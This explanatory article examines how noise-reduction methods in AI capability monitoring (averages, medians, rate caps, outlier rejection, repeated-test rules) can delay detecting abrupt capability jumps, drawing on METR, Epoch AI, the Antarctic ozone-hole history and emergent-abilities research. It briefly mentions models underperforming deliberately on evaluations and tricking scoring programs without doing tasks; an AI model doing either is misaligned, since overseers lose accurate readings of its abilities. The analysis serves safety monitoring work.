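# How noise suppression in AI monitoring can hide abrupt capability jumps

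## What makes AI capability readings noisy, and how are they steadied?

Companies, governments and independent researchers regularly measure what the most advanced AI models can do, so that they notice in time when a model gains an ability that calls for new safeguards. This is called capability monitoring. They track indicators, which are regularly reported numbers such as a benchmark score (the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right) or an index that combines many benchmarks. Indicators also move for reasons unrelated to capability, and that movement is noise. Monitors usually deal with noise by averaging several readings, fitting a trend through them, or waiting for a second reading before acting on the first. These methods can hide a real, abrupt rise in capability, because the first reading after such a rise looks much like a bad measurement.

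One of the most closely watched indicators of AI capability is the time horizon estimated by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, a model only two months older. But as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the test results, ran from 5 hours to 66. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, going from 5 hours to 66 would take about 16 months.

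If the next model reads 30 hours, that value is still well inside the old model's interval. A monitor who acts on it may be reacting to luck on a handful of tasks, but one who waits for another model loses weeks or months if the rise was real. METR faced a similar problem in May 2026, when it added an early Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks, according to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

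### How METR arrives at a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software. The suite later grew to 228. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The model then attempts every task six times inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. Finally METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

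log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the task length in minutes, p is the model's chance of success, α is the model's capability, and β is how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the t at which p equals one half, so log₂ t = α/β. Kwa and colleagues calculated the confidence interval by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts many times, recomputing the horizon each time, and reporting the range that held 95% of the results.

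Small changes in the fitted parameters can move the horizon a lot. In an invented example with α = 6 and β = 0.6, the horizon is 2¹⁰ minutes, about 17 hours. Lowering α to 5.4 halves it. Yet both models would succeed more than 99% of the time on one-minute tasks, and on tasks of eight and a half hours the first would succeed 65% of the time and the second 50%. Telling them apart therefore depends almost entirely on the longest tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate from about fourteen and a half hours, as he remembered it, to something like eight or twenty.

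### Which errors go away with repetition

Averaging n independent readings reduces the typical random error from σ, the error of a single reading, to σ/√n. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, because it shifts every reading in the same direction.

The most obvious random error is that a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging over six runs reduces this error, but only partly, because runs of the same task tend to agree. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied only on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. If the correlation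 between any two runs of a task is ρ, six runs carry as much information as 6/(1 + 5ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.7, for example, six runs would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent runs.

Rerunning the same test is a poor check on a surprising reading, because a model that happened to suit the tasks in the suite will suit them again. More tasks would help. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts only about 230, spread over lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and attributes to this thin coverage an uncertainty that is often a factor of 2 in both directions. New long tasks are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and it may be hard to find anyone willing to do it.

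The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* complains that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly better. The complaint is fair about short-run trends, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Both models faced the same tasks, so they share part of the error, and that part cancels in a comparison.

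Systematic errors come from several places:

- Elicitation, the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out what a model can do, usually errs downward. METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small separate set of tasks, and a poor choice lowers every result that follows. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among leading developers, adds that a low score may reflect refusals or deliberate underperformance.
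- Leaked questions err upward, because a model may have seen the answers in training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public.
- Grading errors go both ways. A model can trick the scoring program without doing the task, so METR has several people review suspicious runs and re-score them. On MMLU, an older general-knowledge benchmark, around 6.5% of the questions contain mistakes, and an honest score cannot go much above 93%.
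- The human times are themselves estimates. For 29% of METR's tasks, usable timings do not exist and an expert's value stands in.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, separately tested the last of these, uncertainty in human times, by carrying it through to the final result. Random error widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variant.

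More generally, a constant bias does little harm to a monitor who looks for abrupt changes, because it cancels out when one reading is compared with the next, but it matters a great deal to a monitor who compares readings with a fixed threshold. A bias that changes partway through can look like a change in capability. When METR moved to its larger suite and new test software in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. Anyone who had joined the old series to the new one would have seen a false jump in GPT-5's capability.

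### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark also stops being useful once it saturates, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. *Interpreting ECI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the typical time to saturation as one to three years. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to address this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which combines scores from around 40 benchmarks and around 200 models.

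The mathematics comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) writes it out for a companion index of mathematics tests. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. In ECI whole benchmarks take the place of questions, and the curve gives an expected score. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores together. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that link their tests. Epoch AI chose the units of the mathematics index to match ECI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet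 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led ECI with 166, and the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's listing of work by Alexander Barry.

The formula also explains why saturated benchmarks are so noisy. With a = 1 and b = 0, a model that improves from θ = 0 to θ = 1 goes from 50% to 73%. The same improvement from θ = 3 to θ = 4 raises the score only from 95% to 98%, a gain that a couple of badly graded questions in every hundred can hide. In a toy model from the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on a very hard mathematics benchmark determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. The formula predicts about the same ratio, since the slope of the curve is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.0475 at 95%. At 14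 ECI points a year, the uncertainty grows from about three weeks of progress to three and a half months. The post includes a warning not to rely on the specific curves. Benchmarks that are far too hard have the same problem, because every model scores near zero.

Combining benchmarks averages out the quirks of each one, but it also dilutes a real advance that shows up in only a few of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software version, so someone who watched only the general score would have missed much of the gain in mathematics. In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Emilia Álvarez and Barry, 2026) changed the statistical model behind the index to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models, but the change did not reduce the dilution.

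The size of a step on such a scale is also hard to interpret. An essay titled *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steep rise in time horizon can therefore occur because the tasks in that range barely differ in difficulty.

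In METR's latest account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The November update added much longer tasks, on which the exponential trend continued. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The update also added tasks that no program can grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Human judges rated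 a small number of attempts on a scale with a few verbal grades, which is too coarse to show whether this advance was large or modest. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

### The steadying methods

Some of the methods below are documented in use on AI capability readings. Others come from statistics and engineering, and are included as options a monitor could try.

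| Method | What it does | Standing in AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average | Replaces each reading with the mean of the last few | Borrowed from statistics; METR pools repeated runs of one model, which is a different thing |
| Exponentially weighted average | New value = λ × latest reading + (1 − λ) × previous value, with λ between 0 and 1, so old readings fade gradually | Borrowed from industrial quality control |
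| Median | Takes the middle one of the last few readings, which a single wild value can hardly move | Borrowed from statistics |
| Outlier rejection | Discards readings that lie too far from the rest | Borrowed in this form; METR re-scores runs after reviewers find a fault |
| Rate cap | Limits how far the reported indicator may move in one reporting period | A proposal; control engineers limit signals to machinery this way |
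| Repeated-measurement rule | Counts a threshold as crossed only after several readings lie above it | A proposal in this strict form; Frontier Model Forum lists repeated runs with varied prompts as good practice |
| Fitted trend line | Replaces individual readings with a line or curve through all of them | In use at METR and Epoch AI |
| Index over many benchmarks | Merges many scores into one | In use at Epoch AI |

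The rate cap is the bluntest of these tools. The methods that METR and Epoch AI describe for their indicators do not include one, but its effects are worth working out because somebody might adopt it.

When METR re-scores a run, its reviewers correct it because they have found out what went wrong with it. Ordinary outlier rejection discards readings merely for being far from the rest, so it would also discard the first reading after a real jump.

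Epoch AI and METR have also often kept only the models that beat every earlier release, a filter that is rarely described as smoothing. This removes the clutter of weaker models, but it lets a lucky high reading become the record. Later models with slightly lower readings are then dropped, even if they are actually better, and the indicator appears to stand still until some model beats that reading.

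### Jumps, changes of pace and alarms

A jump is an abrupt change of level. For example, an indicator might hover around 100, give or take 2, for ten readings, then around 106 from the eleventh on. A change of pace is a lasting change in slope. An indicator that has climbed by one point per reading and climbs by two from the eleventh on has changed pace without jumping. A single event can cause both. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, one of its candidate curves allowed a shift in level and a new slope when reasoning models arrived.

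Suppose the first indicator has an alarm. If it sounds at the thirteenth reading, the detection delay is two readings. If it sounds at the seventh, before anything has happened, it is a false alarm. The false alarm rate is how often the alarm sounds while the underlying capability is unchanged. An alarm with a 5% chance of sounding by accident at each of 20 independent readings has a 64% chance of sounding at least once. Lowering the chance per reading to 1% reduces that to 18%, but the alarm then needs a larger rise, or more readings, to respond to a real change.

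Automated benchmarks are quick to run, but a false alarm can set off slow follow-up work. Frontier Model Forum describes attacks on the model by expert testers and studies of how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task, both of which need specialists and long timelines. A single METR time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. False alarms are more disruptive if a policy ties a pause or a delayed release to them, and repeated false alarms will make staff slower to believe the next alarm.

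## How long does each steadying method delay the detection of a jump?

For the simple steadying methods, a short calculation gives the length of the detection delay.

The delay matters most where a developer uses a measurement to decide when to stop. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training) and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied that he was eager to work on shared measures of this kind. Under such a scheme, a company relying on a slow indicator could pass the limit without knowing it.

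### A jump of ten points

In an invented example, an indicator has stood at 100 and jumps to 110, and an alarm sounds when the reported value reaches 106. The example leaves out noise for now, so every reading is exactly 100 before the jump and exactly 110 after it. Reading 1 is the first reading after the jump. Without steadying, the alarm sounds at reading 1, so an alarm at reading 5 means a detection delay of four readings, or a year if the readings are quarterly.

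An exponentially weighted average with weight 0.2 moves a fifth of the way towards each new reading. The gap to the new level starts at 10 points and shrinks to 8, then 6.4, and after k readings to 10 × 0.8ᵏ. The average has then risen by

10(1 − 0.8ᵏ)

which gives 2, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9 and 6.7 points. It falls a tenth of a point short of the alarm line at reading 4 and crosses at reading 5. In general, for a jump of J points, an alarm line h points above the old level and a weight λ, the alarm sounds at ln(1 − h/J) / ln(1 − λ) readings, rounded up.

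After a 10-point jump, a plain mean of the last nine readings rises in equal steps. After k readings, k of the nine values are 10 points higher, so the mean has risen by 10k/9 points. The rise is 5.6 points at reading 5 and 6.7 at reading 6, when the alarm sounds. In general, a mean of w readings detects a jump of J points after wh/J readings, rounded up, where h is the rise that triggers the alarm.

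The median of nine readings is the fifth when they are sorted by size. After four high readings, the median is still 100. The fifth high reading raises it to 110, so the reported indicator makes the whole jump in one step. A median of w readings, where w is odd, takes (w + 1)/2 high readings to respond.

With a rate cap of 2 points per reading, the reported values are 102, 104 and 106, so the alarm sounds at reading 3. The number of readings needed to trigger the alarm is h divided by the cap, rounded up.

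METR and Epoch AI fit trend lines, which respond to a jump differently from the other methods. Suppose a monitor fits a straight line through the last nine readings by least squares and takes its value at the latest reading. That value is 3.8 points above its old level at the first reading after the jump and 6.9 points above it at the second, where it crosses the threshold. The line tilts upwards to meet the new readings, which makes it cross quickly but also overshoot. Its value is 112.7 at reading 6 and settles at 110 only when all nine readings come from after the jump. A line fitted through more readings responds more slowly, and with thirty readings it crosses at reading 6.

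Strict outlier rejection can be far worse than any of these. Suppose a rule discards every reading more than 5 points from the mean of the last nine accepted ones, and readings jump from 100 to 110. The rule discards the first reading of 110, so the mean stays at 100 and the rule discards every later reading of 110 too. The alarm never sounds, and nobody detects the jump unless they look at the discarded readings.

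### Larger and smaller jumps

The table gives the reading at which each method first reaches the alarm line for three sizes of jump. The last column shows what happens when there is no jump but one faulty reading is 50 points too high.

| Method | Jump of 7 | Jump of 10 | Jump of 50 | One faulty reading of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steadying | 1 | 1 | 1 | False alarm |
| Weighted average, weight 0.2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | False alarm, lasting three readings |
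| Mean of nine | 8 | 6 | 2 | Rises to 105.6, no alarm |
| Median of nine | 5 | 5 | 5 | No effect |
| Rate cap of 2 points | 3 | 3 | 3 | Rises to 102, then returns |
| Straight line through nine | 3 | 2 | 1 | False alarm, lasting four readings |

Averages react sooner to bigger jumps because they pass on a fixed fraction of every change, so they are slowest when a jump barely clears the alarm line. A fifth of a 50-point jump is 10 points, which clears the line at once, and the weighted average triggers the alarm at reading 1 for any jump of 30 points or more. The median and the cap take the same time whether the jump is 10 points or 10,000, provided that it reaches the line.

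The table shows only when each method sets off the alarm. The capped indicator does so after only three readings, but after a jump of 50 points it needs 25 readings to show the true level. With quarterly readings, the 25th comes six years after the first. Until then, a reader of the reported figure can tell that the indicator has passed 106, but not whether the model stands at 107 or 150. This matters if stricter safeguards apply at higher levels. With a second alarm line at 130, the weighted average would reach it at reading 5 and the capped indicator at reading 15.

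The last column shows why someone might accept these delays. At reading 1, a real jump of 50 points gives the same number as a faulty reading 50 points too high, so any method that raises an alarm immediately for the first will also raise one for the second. A method that ignores every run of four bad readings, as a median of nine does, cannot respond to a real jump before the fifth reading.

Blood pressure and pulse monitors in intensive care have the same problem. *Robust Filters for Intensive Care Monitoring*, by Schettlinger, Fried and Gather, reports that moving averages blur sudden shifts and are distorted by stray values. Running medians follow shifts and withstand bad values in up to half of the window, but they do poorly while readings are climbing or falling steadily. The paper also describes a majority rule, which declares a shift when more than half of the last m readings lie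 well to one side of the expected value. According to the paper, the delay can't be shorter than m/2, rounded down, plus one reading, because the rule has to distinguish a shift from a patch of bad readings.

Because AI indicators also climb steadily, smoothing them adds a lag even when there is no jump. On a steady climb, a weighted average with weight 0.2 runs four readings behind, as do the mean and the median of nine. If a monitor smoothed quarterly readings of the Epoch Capabilities Index in any of these three ways, the reported figure would be a year behind even before a jump, which is 14 points too low at the index's recent pace. A cap of 2 points a quarter would be worse, because the index rises by 3.5 points a quarter and the capped figure would fall further behind each time. Smoothing the index's distance from its expected trend, instead of the index itself, avoids the lag as long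 as the trend holds.

### How much noise each method removes

If noise typically moves a single reading σ away from the true level, and the errors are independent, the mean of nine readings is typically off by a third of σ. For an exponentially weighted average with weight λ, SAS's *Constructing EWMA Charts*, a guide to statistical software for quality control, gives the remaining variance as a fraction λ/(2 − λ) of the original. With a weight of 0.2 that is one ninth, so the typical error is also a third of σ. SAS gives λ = 2/(w + 1) as the weight that makes this average as steady as a mean of w readings, and for nine readings that weight is 0.2.

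The median of nine leaves about 0.41σ if the noise is normally distributed, and the straight line through nine readings leaves about 0.61σ. The line responds quickly but leaves nearly twice as much noise as the mean. The effect of a rate cap depends on the size of the noise. If σ is 3 points, a cap of 2 points leaves fluctuations of roughly 1.8 points. If σ is half a point, readings hardly ever differ by more than 2 points, so the cap removes almost no noise.

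With σ at 3 points, each reading of an unsteadied indicator has a 2.3% chance of reaching 106 by accident, or about one false alarm in 44 readings. The two averages reduce σ to 1 point, which puts the line at 106 six standard deviations away, so false alarms almost never happen. This is more protection than anybody needs, so a monitor can lower the line to detect jumps sooner, while accepting a few more false alarms.

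SAS tabulates how many readings an alarm takes on average when its limits lie three standard deviations of the plotted value above and below the old level. For σ of 3 points, that puts the upper limit 9 points up for single readings, but only 3.4 points up for a weighted average with weight 0.25. The second chart has fewer false alarms, one in 503 readings against one in 370. It is also much faster with small jumps:

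| Size of jump | Single readings | Weighted average, weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ (3 points) | 43.9 readings | 11.2 readings |
| 2σ (6 points) | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 3.25σ (about 10 points) | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 4σ (12 points) | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Smoothing does not always delay detection. If a jump is small compared with the noise, a single reading seldom stands out, and an average detects the jump sooner. Single readings are faster only when the jump exceeds about 2.75σ, and for the ten-point jump they are faster by less than half a reading, though neither chart is the fastest possible detector. Most of the delay in the noiseless example arose because the alarm line stayed at 106 when smoothing would have allowed a closer one.

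A monitor can lower the alarm threshold only if the threshold is meant to detect change. If a model becomes dangerous at 106, the smoothed indicator, no matter how little noise it has, will reach 106 after the model does, so the monitor needs an alarm set below 106.

### Waiting for several positives in a row

A repeated-measurement rule also reduces false alarms but slows detection. It requires m positive tests in a row, where a test is positive if the model appears to be over the threshold and negative otherwise. Let p be the chance that any one test is positive, and Eₘ the expected number of tests until the rule is satisfied.

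To get m in a row, the monitor must first get m − 1 in a row, which takes Eₘ₋₁ tests on average, and then run one more. With probability p that test is positive and the wait is over. With probability 1 − p it is negative and the count starts again from nothing. Therefore

Eₘ = Eₘ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₘ

and so Eₘ = (Eₘ₋₁ + 1)/p. Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵐ, which adds up to

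Eₘ = (1 − pᵐ) / ((1 − p)pᵐ)

The same formula gives the time between false alarms and the time to detect a real jump, with a different p for each. Suppose that a test comes out positive by mistake 5% of the time when the model is below the threshold, and correctly 80% of the time once it is above. With a test every three months, the results are:

| Positives required in a row | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait for a real jump |
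|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tests (5 years) | 1.25 tests (3.75 months) |
| 2 | 420 tests (105 years) | 2.8 tests (8.4 months) |
| 3 | 8,420 tests (2,105 years) | 4.8 tests (14.3 months) |

The delays given in months apply to a jump that comes just after a test. If the jump comes at a random moment between two tests, each delay in detecting a real jump is a month and a half shorter on average.

On these numbers, requiring a third positive isn't worth the added delay. It raises the average wait for a false alarm from one century to 21, which is of no practical use, and delays the detection of a real jump by almost six months on average. Some waits are much longer. The first three tests after a jump are all positive only 51% of the time, and in 9% of cases there have still not been three positives in a row after eight tests, or two years. Models keep changing in the meantime. If METR's time horizon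 kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow tenfold in 14.3 months. Such growth would also make later tests more likely to be positive, which would shorten the wait somewhat.

The three-in-a-row rule is slowest when a jump puts a model just over the threshold. If the test then detects the jump half the time, a single positive takes two tests on average, while three in a row take 14, or three and a half years of quarterly testing. Part of the delay comes from requiring an unbroken run, because one missed detection resets the count. With the intensive-care majority rule, which requires at least three positives among the last five tests, the test that detects the jump 80% of the time needs about 3.8 tests instead of 4.8, and false alarms are still more than a thousand tests apart.

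All these figures optimistically assume that each test errs independently of the last. In the monitoring system that Schettlinger and colleagues studied, the blood pressure alarm sounded only after readings stayed beyond the limit for at least four seconds. It still gave false alarms, because faulty readings tended to cluster. AI tests have the same weakness when they share tasks, prompts or grading software. If one false positive raises the chance of another on the next test from 5% to 50%, the average wait for three false positives in a row falls from 8,420 tests to 86. Shared faults, such as poor elicitation, can also hide a real jump in the same way. The three months between tests come from the testing schedule, not the formula, so a monitor who repeats a surprising test at once waits only days or weeks.

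### Flagged readings over Antarctica

The best-known story of outlier rejection delaying a discovery is about the ozone hole. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. Models of the time suggested that changes in total ozone would stay small for at least another decade. The British Antarctic Survey, where all three worked, had measured ozone from the ground at its Halley station since 1956. By 1984 the ozone layer above Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. The three scientists saw no change in air circulation that could explain the loss, and suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to rising chlorine.

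NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had carried two ozone instruments since 1978, but the agency had not announced a hole. In the popular story, its software discarded the low values as errors, and NASA found the hole only when it went back to its data after the British paper. Pukelsheim had heard a version that blamed robust statistics, the family of methods that includes medians and outlier rejection. He asked colleagues for evidence, found none, and eventually wrote to NASA (*Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, 1990).

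Richard McPeters, who led the team that processed the ozone data, replied that the software never deleted readings. It flagged doubtful ones, including every ozone value below 180 Dobson units. A layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at normal temperature and pressure equals 100 units. One of the instruments made about 50 million measurements a year, and transmission errors and other faults inevitably spoiled some of them. Nobody had reported a reliable value below 180 units before 1983. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) give a further, technical reason for the flags in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The software used 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, with totals from 200 to 650 units, to convert measurements of ultraviolet light into amounts of ozone, and it could not reliably process anything far outside that range.

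In October 1983, many readings over Antarctica fell below the limit. NASA's processing was running about nine months behind, so the team did not see them until the following June or July, when the number of flags suddenly rose. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team found the problem within hours, analysed it within days and quickly ruled out a fault in the satellite. It then looked for a second measurement to confirm the readings, but the only data available came from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units while the satellite showed less than 180.

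The South Pole figures were wrong because the instrument's operators had used the wrong wavelengths, and the station's scientists later withdrew the data. Halley's readings would have settled the matter, but the British did not send them to the international archive. The NASA team had to wait for the South Pole readings of October 1984, which matched the satellite's. In December 1984 it submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. The British paper came out three months before the conference.

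McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team, but documents support them on the main points. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt published the conference summary in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), and the South Pole scientists' withdrawal appeared in a journal in 1986. McPeters traced the myth to a television interview in which a NASA colleague who had not worked on the ozone processing at the time gave a mistaken answer. Farman was more critical of NASA. In an oral history interview that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, he recalled that NASA had flagged about 70% of its October data and that nobody was looking at the flags, but he agreed that NASA had kept the readings.

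The flags caused some delay, since the team had to extend the standard profiles downwards before it could map the hole. But judging by the dates, most of the delay had other causes. Of the 22 months between October 1983 and the Prague conference, about eight were spent on the processing backlog, six on confirming the result and eight on waiting for the conference. The six months of confirmation show how a repeated-measurement rule can go wrong, because the first reading was right and the one meant to confirm it was mistaken. The team was eventually alerted when somebody noticed how many flags there were. Having a person check the number of discarded readings would also be the remedy for the hypothetical rule that rejects readings without raising an alarm.

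The British had also been waiting for repeated readings, and for longer. In an oral history interview (Norton, 1999, *Jon Shanklin*), Shanklin recalled first noticing low October values in the late 1970s, though he warned that hindsight might have coloured the memory. Farman did not think a single low October meant much. October values varied widely with the timing of the spring warming, and earlier work had identified the southern autumn, when ozone varies least from day to day, as the best season to look for a change. He remained unconvinced when the next October was low as well. In November 1984 Shanklin wrote up the series of falling October values, which finally persuaded the group to publish.

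The wait allowed time to check the measurements. In the summer of 1981–82, Shanklin took a new instrument to Halley and ran it beside the old one for two weeks, and their readings agreed. The Japanese station at Syowa also recorded low values in 1982. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and the atmosphere, counts the Japanese among the first to publish, but according to Bhartia and McPeters, the Japanese results drew little notice at the time.

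Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983, reporting values around 200 units at Halley and asking whether satellites could confirm them. The letter went to a centre that launched balloons and rockets but did not run the ozone satellite. There is no record that anyone there passed it on to the satellite team, which was looking for such a reading eight months later.

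## Do AI abilities appear suddenly as models are scaled and trained?

A detection delay of several readings does much less harm if capabilities rise gradually than if they jump. Since 2022, researchers have argued about which happens when developers scale models up by making them larger and training them with more data and computing power.

Pretraining loss falls smoothly with scale, along curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude, but scores on particular tasks often don't improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which models scored near chance up to a certain scale and well above it afterwards. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores in OpenAI's GPT-3 family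 stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

Such thresholds were hard to foresee. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the reason and proposed trying another. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any major change of design.

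The definition does not specify how abrupt the change must be, and the available models were too far apart in size to show how abrupt it was. In early 2023, outside researchers could query four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so a gradual rise in ability could look like a jump between the two.

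### How all-or-nothing scoring steepens a rise

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. If only a perfect answer earns a point, the expected score is p¹⁰.

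| Chance of getting each token right | All-or-nothing score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the score only to 11%, but a further rise half as large, to 0.95, increases it to 60%. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises.

Schaeffer and colleagues linked this to scale through the loss per token, ℓ, which they assumed to fall smoothly as models grow. Since p = e^(−ℓ), an answer of L tokens earns an expected score of

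e^(−Lℓ)

For this score to climb from 10% to 90%, ℓ has to fall by a factor of about 22, whatever the length of the answer. Longer answers only shift the climb to larger models. If ℓ halved with every doubling of model size, the climb would take about a 22-fold increase in size. The three researchers acknowledged that errors are not really independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves.

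"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When only fully correct answers got credit, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest model. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size.

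Small tests can make an ability seem to appear even more suddenly. A model with a 0.5 probability of getting each token right gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every model in the family scored above chance.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks with 39 preferred scoring methods. Two of these methods accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because its significance depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two methods. As a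 more direct test, they took tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grades had jumped and re-scored its answers with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities that a model gives to the options. The jumps disappeared.

### Rises that survive a change of score

Later work on multiple-choice tests got a different result. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion training tokens. When they plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, the scores of all three models fell on the same curves.

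Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. These four were the general-knowledge test MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and one set of math word problems in English and another in Chinese. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed close to chance on these four. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training data and their way of splitting text into tokens.

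For MMLU and C-Eval, they repeated the analysis with continuous scores. The probability the models gave to the right answer also stayed at chance until the loss threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but this had little to do with knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that starts by giving high probability to wrong answers can improve to 0.75 just by spreading its probability more evenly, without getting any more answers right. The models beat 0.75 only once their loss fell below the threshold. A smooth Brier curve, like the ones Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, is therefore not enough to show that an ability was growing all along.

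Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, likewise still saw emergence on MMLU and a commonsense test when they used a continuous, probability-based score. In both studies, though, scores climbed gradually once they rose above chance. The curve still bends under a continuous score, but the bend is closer to a change of pace than to a jump. Extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would have missed the bend, but an alarm soon after it would still have left time to act.

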